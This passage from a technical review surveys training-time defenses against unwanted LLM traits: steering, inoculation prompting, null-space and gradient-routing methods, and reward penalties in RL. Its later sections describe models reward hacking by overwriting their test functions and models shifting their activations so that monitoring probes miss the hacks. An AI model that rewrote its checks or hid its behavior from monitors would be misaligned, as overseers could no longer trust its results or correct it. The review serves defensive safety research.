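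This result matters for CAFT, which removes the unwanted part from both the activations and the gradient. Nadaf likewise found that projecting directions out of the weight gradient did not reduce misalignment, while projecting them out of the activations did. CAFT's protection may therefore depend mainly on deleting the concept from the forward pass. The evidence is indirect because the two studies used different behaviors, models and directions, and neither separately tested the forward and backward parts of the same projection.

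### Does the defense make the data easier to predict?

A common explanation of both defenses is that they account for the trait in the training data. If the prompt already includes an instruction to be cruel, a cruel answer is easier to predict, so training has less error to correct by changing the weights. If this explanation is right, the loss on evil answers should be lower when the prompt or vector is present.

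Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompting lowered the average loss per token from 3.70 with nothing added to 3.36 with the evil prompts. Steering with the evil vector at ε = 2 raised it to 3.97, about the same as with a random vector of equal length. Steering lowered the loss only at strengths up to 1, with a minimum at 0.75, but the protection kept improving at higher strengths. The evil score was 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. Preventative steering can therefore work without making the data easier to predict.

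The loss and the gradient are closely connected. Adding εv at every token means that

dL/dε = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ)·v

so the loss is lowest at the strength where the total push along v changes from toward the trait to away from it. In the illustration this happens at s = 1. At s = 2.5 the loss starts at 1.125, higher than the 0.5 without s, and training drives w down to −1.5. A higher loss and a stronger push away from the trait are both consequences of adding too much. Grant and colleagues suggest that the loss and the gradient may be two measures of the same training signal, since the loss reflects the size of the model's errors and the gradient reflects their direction.

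### Checking a vector before training

The gradient measurement needs only a few hundred examples and no training, so a developer could use it to test a vector before training with it. In one test, the evil vector pushed the gradient away from both evil and sycophancy, while the sycophancy vector pushed it away only from sycophancy. The results of training matched these measurements. At a strength of 5, the evil vector reduced learned sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but the sycophancy vector reduced learned evil only from 91.7 to 81.4.

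The check also predicted a failure in Qwen3-4B. Training on hallucinated answers already pushed this model away from the hallucination vector without any defense, so steering had nothing to reverse. The final hallucination score was 98.5 with steering and 99.2 without it. For pirate speech in the same model, steering with the vector reversed the gradient and reduced the score from 95.2 to 2.5.

A vector also has to represent the trait. When Grant and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for evil answers, the judge rated none of its 1,000 responses as evil, and nearly all were refusals. The vector extracted from these responses separated refusals from normal answers and gave no protection. They then had Qwen3-4B process evil answers written by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and extracted a vector from the resulting activations. Steering with this vector reduced the evil score from 90.4 to 42.2. When a model refuses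 to produce examples of a trait, a developer can therefore sometimes use another model's text to extract the vector.

### What remains unexplained

The gradient along the trait vector explains only part of preventative steering's effect. Removing that component of the gradient during training weakened the protection, but the evil score was still 43.2, less than half of the undefended score. Grant and colleagues calculate that at most about 8% of the squared size of the change steering makes to the gradient lies along the evil vector, and they don't know how much the rest contributes.

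Inoculation prompting is even harder to explain this way, because removing the same part of the gradient did not weaken it at all. The researchers also tried to imitate it with steering, by measuring the average shift the prompts caused in each layer's activations and adding those shifts during training instead of the prompts. The imitation protected the model, with an evil score of 13.0, but its gradients resembled those of inoculation prompting less than the undefended gradients did. Apparently, two defenses can shift activations similarly on average and still train the weights differently.

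The size of the gradient shift also does not predict the strength of the protection. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hallucination vector at ε = 9 shifted the gradient nearly 16 times as much as inoculation prompting did, but steering reduced hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0, while inoculation prompting reduced it to 60.7. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering also shifted the gradient more for evil, yet the evil score was 55.8 with steering, compared with 0.9 with a single inoculation prompt. The Llama difference may partly reflect the chosen strengths, since steering preserved 97% of the capitals in the calibration runs and inoculation prompting preserved 83%.

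### Behavior that returns with the right prompt

A model with a low trait score without the inoculation prompt may still show the behavior when the prompt is restored. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on five sets of bad advice, with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt restored.

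Restoring a prompt that asks for malice is a demanding test, but some of the misalignment also returned with less direct prompts, such as requests for unusual tips. Riché and colleagues found the same problem with prompts that negated the original or only shared a keyword with it, so someone could trigger the behavior by accident.

Kwon and colleagues could partly predict which prompts would do this from the model's activations. For each test prompt, they recorded the activation just before the model began its answer and measured its similarity to the average activation on the inoculated training examples. In the 7-billion-weight model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, while the similarity of the prompts' text had a correlation of 0.67. For a model inoculated against capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for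 text. The activation correlations may be somewhat too high because the researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation. They also don't show that similar activations cause the behavior to return.

Preventative steering adds a vector during training instead of a prompt, so there is no training prompt that a user could later type into a chat. An ordinary prompt might still shift the activations in a similar way, though. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, changing the system prompt affected the results, which shows that context matters for steering too.

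### Side effects on refusal

Preventative steering can also change behaviors the developer wasn't trying to affect. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests. One of their three safety benchmarks, HarmBench, measures the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

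| Model, trained on hallucinated answers | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The hallucination vector changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96 in every model. Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across strengths, and coherence did not fall. A developer who checked only hallucination, coherence and MMLU would have missed the change in refusal.

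In this case the side effect made the models safer, perhaps partly by reversing damage from the fine-tuning. Training on the hallucinated answers seems to have weakened refusal by itself. Without steering, Llama's attack success was 61% after training on hallucinated answers and only 8% after training on sycophantic ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector mostly counteracted this damage. They did not report whether the steered models also refused more harmless requests, which would be a drawback.

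The sycophancy vector reduced its own trait more in two of the three models, and its effects on refusal were mixed. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, attack success on HarmBench started and ended at 48%, but compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Using only one of these benchmarks could therefore have been misleading for either model.

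Every result in this audit comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals, so the smaller sycophancy shifts could be chance. The large falls with the hallucination vector are less likely to be chance because they appeared in all three models. But Tang and colleagues did not test a random vector of the same length, so we can't tell how much of the fall was specific to the hallucination direction.

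## How can a weight-space description prevent a behavior during training?

Preventative steering and CAFT change the activations during fine-tuning and let the weights adjust freely. A developer can instead control the weight updates, either by restricting the directions in which the weights may move or by deciding which weights learn from which examples. Researchers have mostly used the first approach to keep a model refusing harmful requests while it learns a new task, and the second to remove knowledge, such as knowledge of virology. In an early test, they also used the second approach to keep a small agent in a grid world away from unwanted squares, but they have only recently applied it to unwanted behaviors in large language models.

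### Projecting every step or only the result

The simplest restriction removes a protected direction from each gradient before it changes the weights. If g is the gradient and d is a unit vector in weight space, each training step becomes

−η(g − (g·d)d)

With plain gradient descent, the weights then never move along d. If the directions that matter for safety stay the same, this would also stop the drift that Springer and colleagues describe, in which the gradient at first avoids those directions but later turns toward them. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, list two methods of this type, SafeGrad and SPF, which remove the parts of the task gradient that conflict with safety.

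A developer could also train normally and project the total change once at the end, but the result would differ. Suppose a model's output is x + y, both weights start at zero, the task requires an output of 2, and the developer wants to leave y unchanged. Ordinary training raises both weights equally and ends at (1, 1). Undoing the change to y afterwards leaves (1, 0), so the model loses half of what it learned. If the developer blocks changes to y at every step, x rises to 2 and the model learns the whole task.

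Training can produce an unwanted behavior in the same indirect way. If the output of 2 were sycophancy, blocking y would not have prevented it. This may be why Nadaf's gradient projection, which kept matrices from changing along his persona directions, had almost no effect on misalignment.

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam can move the weights along a protected direction even when the developer projects that direction out of the gradient, because they rescale the step for each weight separately. For example, if the protected direction is d = (0.8, 0.6), projecting it out of the gradient (1, 0) leaves (0.36, −0.48). Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, in proportion to (1, −1), which has a dot product of 0.2 with d, so the weights still move along d. A developer can avoid this by projecting the optimizer's final step or building the projection into the layer.

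### Leaving chosen inputs unaffected

A developer may not know which weight directions to protect, but may have prompts that the model already handles well. Let the columns of X be a layer's input activations for those prompts. The null-space condition requires that the update have no effect on them:

ΔW·X = 0

Suppose the only stored activation is (3, 4), whose unit vector is u = (0.6, 0.8). The matrix P = I − uuᵀ has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and it removes the part of any input that lies along u. If training would have produced a ΔW with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), the layer uses ΔWP instead, with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (0, 0).

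| Input | Change in first output, ΔW | Change in first output, ΔWP |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), stored | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 5), similar to the stored input | 3 | −0.48 |
| (4, −3), perpendicular to it | 4 | 4 |

The null-space condition restricts weights, but P comes entirely from activations. The developer runs the model on selected prompts and records each layer's inputs, much as in extracting a trait vector. The condition applies to the input side of the matrix, restricting which inputs an update can respond to, whereas Nadaf's gradient projection restricted what an update could write to the output.

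Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, use this condition in GuardSpace. They place P inside a LoRA adapter, so that a layer computes (W′ + BAP)h. The update BAP then satisfies the condition for any values of A and B and with any optimizer. To build P, they run harmful prompts through the original model, compute XXᵀ, and keep the eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero, which are directions along which none of the stored activations have a component.

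If every adapted layer met the condition exactly, the whole model would process the stored prompts as before. The first layer's output would be unchanged, so the next layer would receive the same input, and so on through the remaining layers. However, the condition covers only the prompt tokens, so it preserves the first token of the answer but not necessarily the later ones.

The condition may also hold only approximately. Most matrices in Llama 2 7B take 4,096 inputs, and 520 prompts of ten tokens each give 5,200 activations, which could span all 4,096 dimensions and leave no exact null space. An implementation would then have to treat very small eigenvalues as zero. This approximation is reasonable because Kim and colleagues found that a few directions dominate the activations from safety data.

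GuardSpace also changes the adapter's starting weights. It decomposes W·XXᵀ into ranked pieces, moves the 128 weakest into the adapter, assuming they matter least on harmful prompts, and freezes the rest. It subtracts the adapter's starting contribution from W to get W′, so adding the adapter doesn't change the model's behavior before training.

Zhang and colleagues tested each part separately by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on math problems, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to new malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

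| Fine-tuning method | Harmful score | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| LoRA with the new starting weights | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| LoRA with the projector P | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| GuardSpace (both) | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector accounts for nearly all of the protection, and the starting weights mainly help with math. As the share of harmful examples rose from zero to 20%, GuardSpace's harmful score stayed between 1.2% and 3.6%, while LoRA's went from 8.8% to 60.0%. The projector needs enough prompts to work well. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and settled at 4–6% with more than about 220.

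A related null-space method, SaLoRA, did less well in another group's tests. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 3 models on harmless math problems, jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often with SaLoRA than with ordinary LoRA (9.4% against 8.2% on one model, and 6.6% against 5.8% on the other). Fine-tuning on harmless data had done little damage for SaLoRA to prevent, so this is a weaker test than training on harmful examples.

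The null-space condition preserves the model's existing responses to a certain kind of input. That suits refusals, which are responses to harmful requests. Sycophancy and emergent misalignment appear in answers to ordinary questions. Storing the activations from those questions to prevent these behaviors would also prevent the model from learning better answers. GuardSpace's tests measured only responses to malicious prompts, so they don't show whether its models learned to give bad advice in response to other prompts.

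### Changing coordinates before freezing weights

A less strict approach is to freeze the weights that matter most for safety and train the others. But a layer's response to a harmful prompt depends on combinations of weights, so training the unfrozen ones can still change it. Suppose one row of a matrix is (2, 1), so its output for the input (3, 4) is 10. If the developer freezes the first weight and training raises the second to 2, the output becomes 14.

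Kim and colleagues describe the same row in different coordinates. The unit vector (0.6, 0.8) points along the input (3, 4), and the unit vector (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to it. The row (2, 1) equals 2 times the first vector plus 1 times the second. If the developer freezes the coefficient 2 and training raises the other coefficient from 1 to 2, the row becomes (2.8, 0.4). Both original weights have changed, but the output for (3, 4) is still 10.

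Their method, WSR-Tune, finds these coordinates by applying singular value decomposition to the activations that harmful prompts and safe refusals produce. It then measures how strongly the loss on those refusals depends on each coefficient and freezes the top 10% in each layer. It freezes a direction's coefficients only in the rows where they seem to matter, whereas the null-space condition for that direction would freeze them in every row.

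Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmless math problems to see how much the new coordinates add. They averaged jailbreak success across direct harmful requests and three kinds of attack.

| Method | Jailbreak success | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.78% | 41.17% |
| Freezing important weights, original coordinates | 9.17% | 40.41% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.90% | 38.99% |

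Freezing the important weights in the original coordinates gave most of the protection. The new coordinates reduced jailbreaks by another 2.3 points but also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and neither difference is certain because the experiment used a single random seed. WSR-Tune had the best combined score on all six models in the main comparisons, although its advantage was small where ordinary fine-tuning had caused little damage. In Gemma 2 9B, jailbreak success was 4.99% with WSR-Tune and 5.37% without it.

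The new coordinates target safety more precisely. On examples Kim and colleagues had not used to choose the coefficients, the frozen directions covered 53% of the squared size of safety activations and 36% of that of math activations, a ratio of 1.48, compared with 1.12 in the original coordinates. But protecting safety still restricts much of what math uses, which is consistent with the overlap Ponkshe and colleagues found between safety and useful learning.

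### SafeLoRA and the cost in skill

SafeLoRA runs once, after training, and needs no prompts. It compares each finished update with its projection onto the weight difference between the aligned and unaligned models, and substitutes the projection if the two are too dissimilar. AsFT uses the same kind of weight difference but constrains the updates throughout training.

GuardSpace discards the part of an update that responds to safety-related inputs, while SafeLoRA keeps the part that lies in the alignment directions. If those directions also carry harmful learning, as Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest, SafeLoRA will preserve some of it.

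Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested how much this projection reduces a model's skill. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets. A program could check the answers in four of the datasets, so the researchers could choose the training settings by accuracy, as a practitioner would. They then asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions and used the classifier Llama Guard to judge the answers. The table compares the most accurate version of each method in five of the 16 combinations of model and checkable dataset.

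| Model and task | LoRA accuracy | LoRA harmful answers | SafeLoRA accuracy | SafeLoRA harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, math | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 8B, science with reasoning | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 8B, math | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 8B, science with reasoning | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen 4B, science with one-letter answers | 86.9% | 48.7% | 85.9% | 5.8% |

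SafeLoRA reduced harmful answers in 11 of the 16 combinations and increased them in the other five. It improved accuracy in some Qwen models but in none of the Llama models. Choosing the safest SafeLoRA version instead of the most accurate one could greatly reduce accuracy. For Llama 8B on math, the safest version reduced harmful answers to 2.5% but lowered accuracy to 49.7%.

Much of the apparent harm in the last row, where SafeLoRA seems most successful, came from how the judge labeled the answers. This is the model that had begun to answer harmful requests with single letters, many of which Llama Guard labeled unsafe. SafeLoRA made the answers more coherent, so it would have lowered the score even without making the model more cautious. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity is high when another language model assigns the text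 a low probability.

The choice of test questions also affected the results. After fine-tuning on math, Llama 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one safety benchmark and more on another. These problems could affect the GuardSpace and WSR-Tune results as well. GuardSpace's evaluation also relied on an automatic classifier, and the main WSR-Tune evaluation counted an attack as successful whenever the answer didn't begin with a refusal phrase, so even a nonsense answer would count. However, Kim and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a language-model judge, and their method's advantage remained.

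### Deciding which weights learn what

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted material but confines it to weights that the developer will delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. Each training example has a label, and the label selects a mask m, a list of numbers that multiplies the gradient:

Δθ = −η · m(label) ⊙ g

For an unwanted example, m is typically 1 for the deletable weights and 0 for the rest, so the example updates only the deletable weights. The forward pass still uses all the weights.

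If the developer can label every unwanted example, leaving those examples out is simpler than routing. Routing is more useful when some labels are missing. Suppose the strength of a trait is k + d, where the developer will keep k and delete d, and both start at zero. Examples that show the trait push the sum toward 1. Labeled ones update only d, and unlabeled ones update both. If half of these examples have labels, d receives twice as many updates as k, and training ends with d = 2/3 and k = 1/3. Deleting d leaves a third of the trait. If the developer had filtered out the labeled half instead, the remaining examples would have pushed k to 1.

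k learns less from the unlabeled examples because d already supplies part of the trait. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It resembles preventative steering, except that the model learns d during training, whereas the steering vector is fixed beforehand.

In their main language experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories about forests and trees. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed selected words from those stories to the new neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When some of the forest stories were unlabeled, this method removed more of this learning than data filtering did. But the model also became worse at other stories, and the decline grew with the amount of data they routed.

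They also trained a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing just 20 word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the chosen neurons at first raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on biology text. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then tried to restore the biology knowledge by training on two biology documents. The loss remained higher than before the deletion, by 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on ordinary text. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed fragments, so the deletion had removed more than those words.

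### Larger models and missing labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed the procedure to reduce the damage from deletion. The new version switches off the deletable weights in the forward pass on some examples known to be harmless, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. It also masks the gradients of the weights. The 2024 version masked gradients at the activations, which also disturbed what earlier layers learned.

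To measure how much unwanted learning still reached the permanent weights, they trained models on English and Spanish stories and then tried to remove the Spanish. For a model with 64 million weights, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabeled text. This leakage was larger in smaller models.

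They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data, but it needed about 5% more training to reach that level. The removal was also hard to undo. Relearning the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, compared with 50 steps when a standard method had removed the knowledge after training.

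*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to models with up to 5 billion weights. It added a separate small module for each sensitive subject, so a developer could switch subjects on and off for different users. The resulting models closely matched models trained on filtered data at every size, and when only part of the sensitive data had labels, routing removed far more than filtering did. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. Hazardous text updates only the removable networks and the router, and general text cannot use the removable networks.

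All of these experiments removed knowledge of a subject or a language, which is tied to particular texts. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's tests without doing the task as intended. Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. Labeled hacks update only the deletable adapter, at double strength, so that routing doesn't weaken the overall push toward the labeled behavior. The Adam optimizer would largely cancel the doubling, so they had to modify it.

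Most of their experiments use reinforcement learning, but the largest uses supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained hacks, and they labeled only a fifth of the hacks. They tested the trained model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that explicitly asked for hacks.

With that prompt, the GRAFT model never hacked. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on about 30% of the tasks, and a model with the same two adapters but no routing hacked on about 80%. GRAFT also solved as many tasks honestly as the perfectly filtered model did. Without the prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of the tasks, so the benefit was hard to see, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run. Ward and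 colleagues also note that refusing to hack when the user asks for it isn't necessarily desirable, so GRAFT's zero hacking rate is evidence of how strongly routing can suppress a tendency, not that the model is better overall.

It is still unclear whether absorption explains these results. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the deletable weights than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs. In small exploratory experiments, Ward and colleagues did not find a similarly strong separation between their two adapters. Routing can fail in two ways. Ordinary examples update both adapters, so useful skills can end up in the deletable one and disappear when it is removed. The permanent adapter can also learn unlabeled hacks if they have too little in common with the labeled ones.

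### What the developer needs beforehand

None of these methods requires a trait vector, but each depends on other information:

| Method | What the developer needs | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| GuardSpace | A few hundred harmful prompts | Throughout training |
| WSR-Tune | Harmful prompts with safe refusals | Throughout training |
| SafeLoRA | An aligned model and its unaligned base version | Once, after training |
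| Gradient routing | Labels for some of the unwanted examples | Throughout training, with a deletion at the end |

Harmful prompts are easy to get from public benchmarks, and many developers release both a base model and an aligned one. These resources reflect behavior the model already has, so they can help preserve refusals but contain little information about new habits the model might learn from the fine-tuning data. SafeLoRA in particular can protect only what alignment training changed.

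Gradient routing is the most direct of these methods for preventing a new trait because its labels mark the unwanted behavior itself. Labeling a fifth of the hacks was enough in the 32-billion-weight experiment, but Ward and colleagues chose that fifth at random. A real monitor would tend to miss particular kinds of hack, possibly those least like the examples it catches.

Labels for whole examples also can't separate two traits that always occur together. In Riché and colleagues' data, every answer gives reckless advice in French. A label that marks these answers as unwanted would route the French to the deletable weights too, so deleting those weights would remove both traits. Cloud and colleagues routed individual words, which could help if the unwanted trait appeared only in certain words, but recklessness is usually spread across a whole answer.

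## Does prevention work when the model is trained by reinforcement learning?

Most experiments so far fine-tuned models on fixed sets of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data. It makes several attempts at each task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. An intervention on the forward pass therefore changes both the model's attempts and the gradient.

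Much of the research on preventing unwanted behavior during reinforcement learning concerns reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by overwriting the tests meant to check its program. The model can discover such exploits by trial and error, even if the training data contains no examples of them.

### Learning from its own attempts

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each prompt, often 16, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ. Its advantage compares that reward with the rest of the group:

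Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training follows the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning on each attempt, multiplied by the attempt's advantage, apart from some limits on the size of the update. It makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a program gets a reward of 0.5 for running and another 3 for passing the tests. Out of four attempts, two are hacks that get 3.5 and two are honest attempts that fail the tests and get 0.5. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantage is 1 for each hack and −1 for each failure, and training reinforces hacking. If all four attempts had been hacks, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

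Reinforcement learning complicates preventative steering because adding a hacking vector makes hacks more common during training. If the steered model hacks on every attempt, it never produces an honest solution for training to reinforce. But a model that already earns full reward from one hack has less to gain from discovering another. Ward and colleagues saw both effects with gradient routing, which uses a deletable adapter instead of a vector to produce the hacks.

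In a reinforcement learning test of preventative steering, Qwen3-8B had to combine given integers into an expression equal to a target number, then return the expression with a function that tests it. The reward depended on the returned test, so the model could earn the full reward by substituting a test that always passes. Without a defense, it learned to do this on most attempts. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting both reduced this reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Gradient routing reduced it almost to zero and left the model better at solving the problems honestly than either of the other methods did.

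This evidence is limited because it comes from one model in one environment, with three training runs per baseline. Results can vary a lot between runs. In *Steering RL Training*, a 2025 benchmark on coding problems, some runs with inoculation prompting ended with little hacking, while in others the model learned the hack almost completely.

### Models that rewrite their own tests

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems, using the rewards in the example above. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, but no prompt told them to. Training went through three phases in both models, across five random seeds:

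1. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but failed to gain from it. Their new tests made real checks, which their own programs could not pass.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, but rarely succeeded.
3. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time with functions that printed a success message and checked nothing. These hacks soon dominated.

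Wu and Tang think the models returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. When they used easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama still did. They also limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, which could also overwrite its tests. All ten undefended runs on a hard set of problems learned to hack, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. Choosing problems the model can sometimes solve is therefore a partial defense that requires no direction in weight space or activation space.

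### The shortcut direction

Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that did not involve coding to find a direction for hacking. In one pair, the first speaker plans to raise a score by closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the second plans to fix the underlying problem. They used 60 pairs to compute the average difference in activations at the last token, as with other trait vectors, and kept the other 20 for testing. The shortcut direction d ranked all 20 test pairs correctly.

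An attempt's shortcut score is the dot product of its activations with the shortcut direction d. The average score rose as models learned to hack and stayed flat in models that could not overwrite the tests. In the models that hacked, hacks tended to score clearly higher than other attempts. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely. The example pairs for the shortcut direction describe gaming a metric, so the direction may be closer to reward hacking than the label "non-coding" suggests.

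Wu and Tang also re-extracted the direction from trained models. Each new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, whether or not the model had learned to hack, so the contrast between these sentences looked almost the same after training.

### Lowering the reward of suspicious attempts

Their defense, Advantage Modification, lowers the reward of attempts with high shortcut scores before GRPO computes the advantages. It first standardizes each score s within its group:

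z = (s − group mean) / max(group standard deviation, 0.1)

Attempts with a z of zero or less keep their reward. For the others, Wu and Tang tried two penalties of strength α:

additive: r′ = r − αz

multiplicative: r′ = r × (1 − α / (1 + e⁻ᶻ))

If the hacks among the four attempts from before have shortcut scores of 3 and the honest failures have scores of 1, then the hacks have z = 1 and the honest attempts keep their reward of 0.5.

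| Penalty | New reward for each hack | Advantage of each hack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1 |
| Additive, α = 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Multiplicative, α = 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Multiplicative, α = 2 | −1.62 | −1 |

The first two penalties have no effect here because the hacks still earn more reward than the honest failures, and dividing by the standard deviation restores their full advantage. At α = 2, the multiplicative penalty, which Wu and Tang describe as a discount, makes the reward negative for every attempt with an above-average shortcut score. This may explain why Phi's hack rate fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2. However, a correct, honest solution also loses its whole reward if its shortcut score is even slightly above average.

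The description of the method probably contains a mistake. As described, the method takes the shortcut score from the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every attempt in a group, so every z would be zero and the method would penalize nothing. Since the penalty clearly had an effect, the score presumably came from the attempts themselves, as it did in the analysis of hacking. Anyone reproducing the method would have to work out which tokens to use.

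The table shows the results at α = 2. Wu and Tang measured hacking when the model could overwrite the tests, and coding accuracy when the tests were protected.

| Training condition | Phi, hack rate | Phi, accuracy | Llama, hack rate | Llama, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Projection during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
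| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests protected during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative penalty gave the lowest hack rates of the four defenses and recovered most of the accuracy lost to hacking. However, models trained with it still hacked far more often than models that never had the chance to learn to hack. Wu and Tang chose α from Phi's results, which could make the penalty look more effective on Phi than it is, but the same setting also worked for Llama. The penalty reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B.

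Projection during generation removes the positive part of the activations along d while the model writes its attempts. It is the closest counterpart here to CAFT and was the weakest defense. Any hack the model still produces receives the full reward, so training can reinforce ways of hacking that don't depend on d.

### Hiding from the detector

Penalizing a model for a signal in its activations can train it to drop the undesirable behavior, but it risks training the model to continue the behavior with activations that no longer show the signal.

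Advantage Modification can reward the second option. Suppose one hack in the example has a shortcut score of 5, while the other hack and the honest failures each have a score of 1. With the multiplicative penalty at α = 2, the advantages become about −1.4 for the first hack, 1.4 for the second, and 0 for the honest failures. The second hack had an advantage of 1 without the penalty, so the defense reinforces it more strongly. This happens because advantages are relative, so lowering one attempt's reward raises the advantage of the others. Wu and Tang penalize only above-average scores to avoid encouraging models to suppress the signal, but this doesn't prevent the effect.

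Wu and Tang did not test whether their models learned to hide hacking. They measured the stability of the direction d only in models trained without the penalty, so their result is not evidence about models trained with it. Even a stable direction would not rule out hiding, because the sentences could still differ along d while hacks stopped producing activations along it. The fall in hacking is real, because they counted rewritten tests rather than shortcut scores, but the remaining hacks may have become harder to detect.

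Wong and colleagues tested for hiding directly. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, on data from outside the coding environment. In ten training runs, they lowered the reward of attempts that the probe flagged. They then gave the same text to the original and trained models and compared the probe's scores. Because the text is identical, a lower score for the trained model means that its activations have shifted.

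Most runs still learned to hack. The models first learned hacks the probe had missed from the start. Later, their activations also shifted, which lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training never used the probe's gradient, so a lower reward was enough to cause the shift.

A probe trained on hacks from the same environment worked much better, but it did not prevent hiding. It suppressed hacking in new runs, but its scores still drifted down by 0.32. The scores did not drift when the researchers repeated the runs that had supplied the probe's training data. The earlier result in *Steering RL Training* fits this pattern. Its probe also learned from hacks on the same kind of problem, and penalizing flagged attempts kept hacking at 0% in all three runs. However, those runs were half as long, and the study did not measure shifts in activations separately from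 changes in the text.

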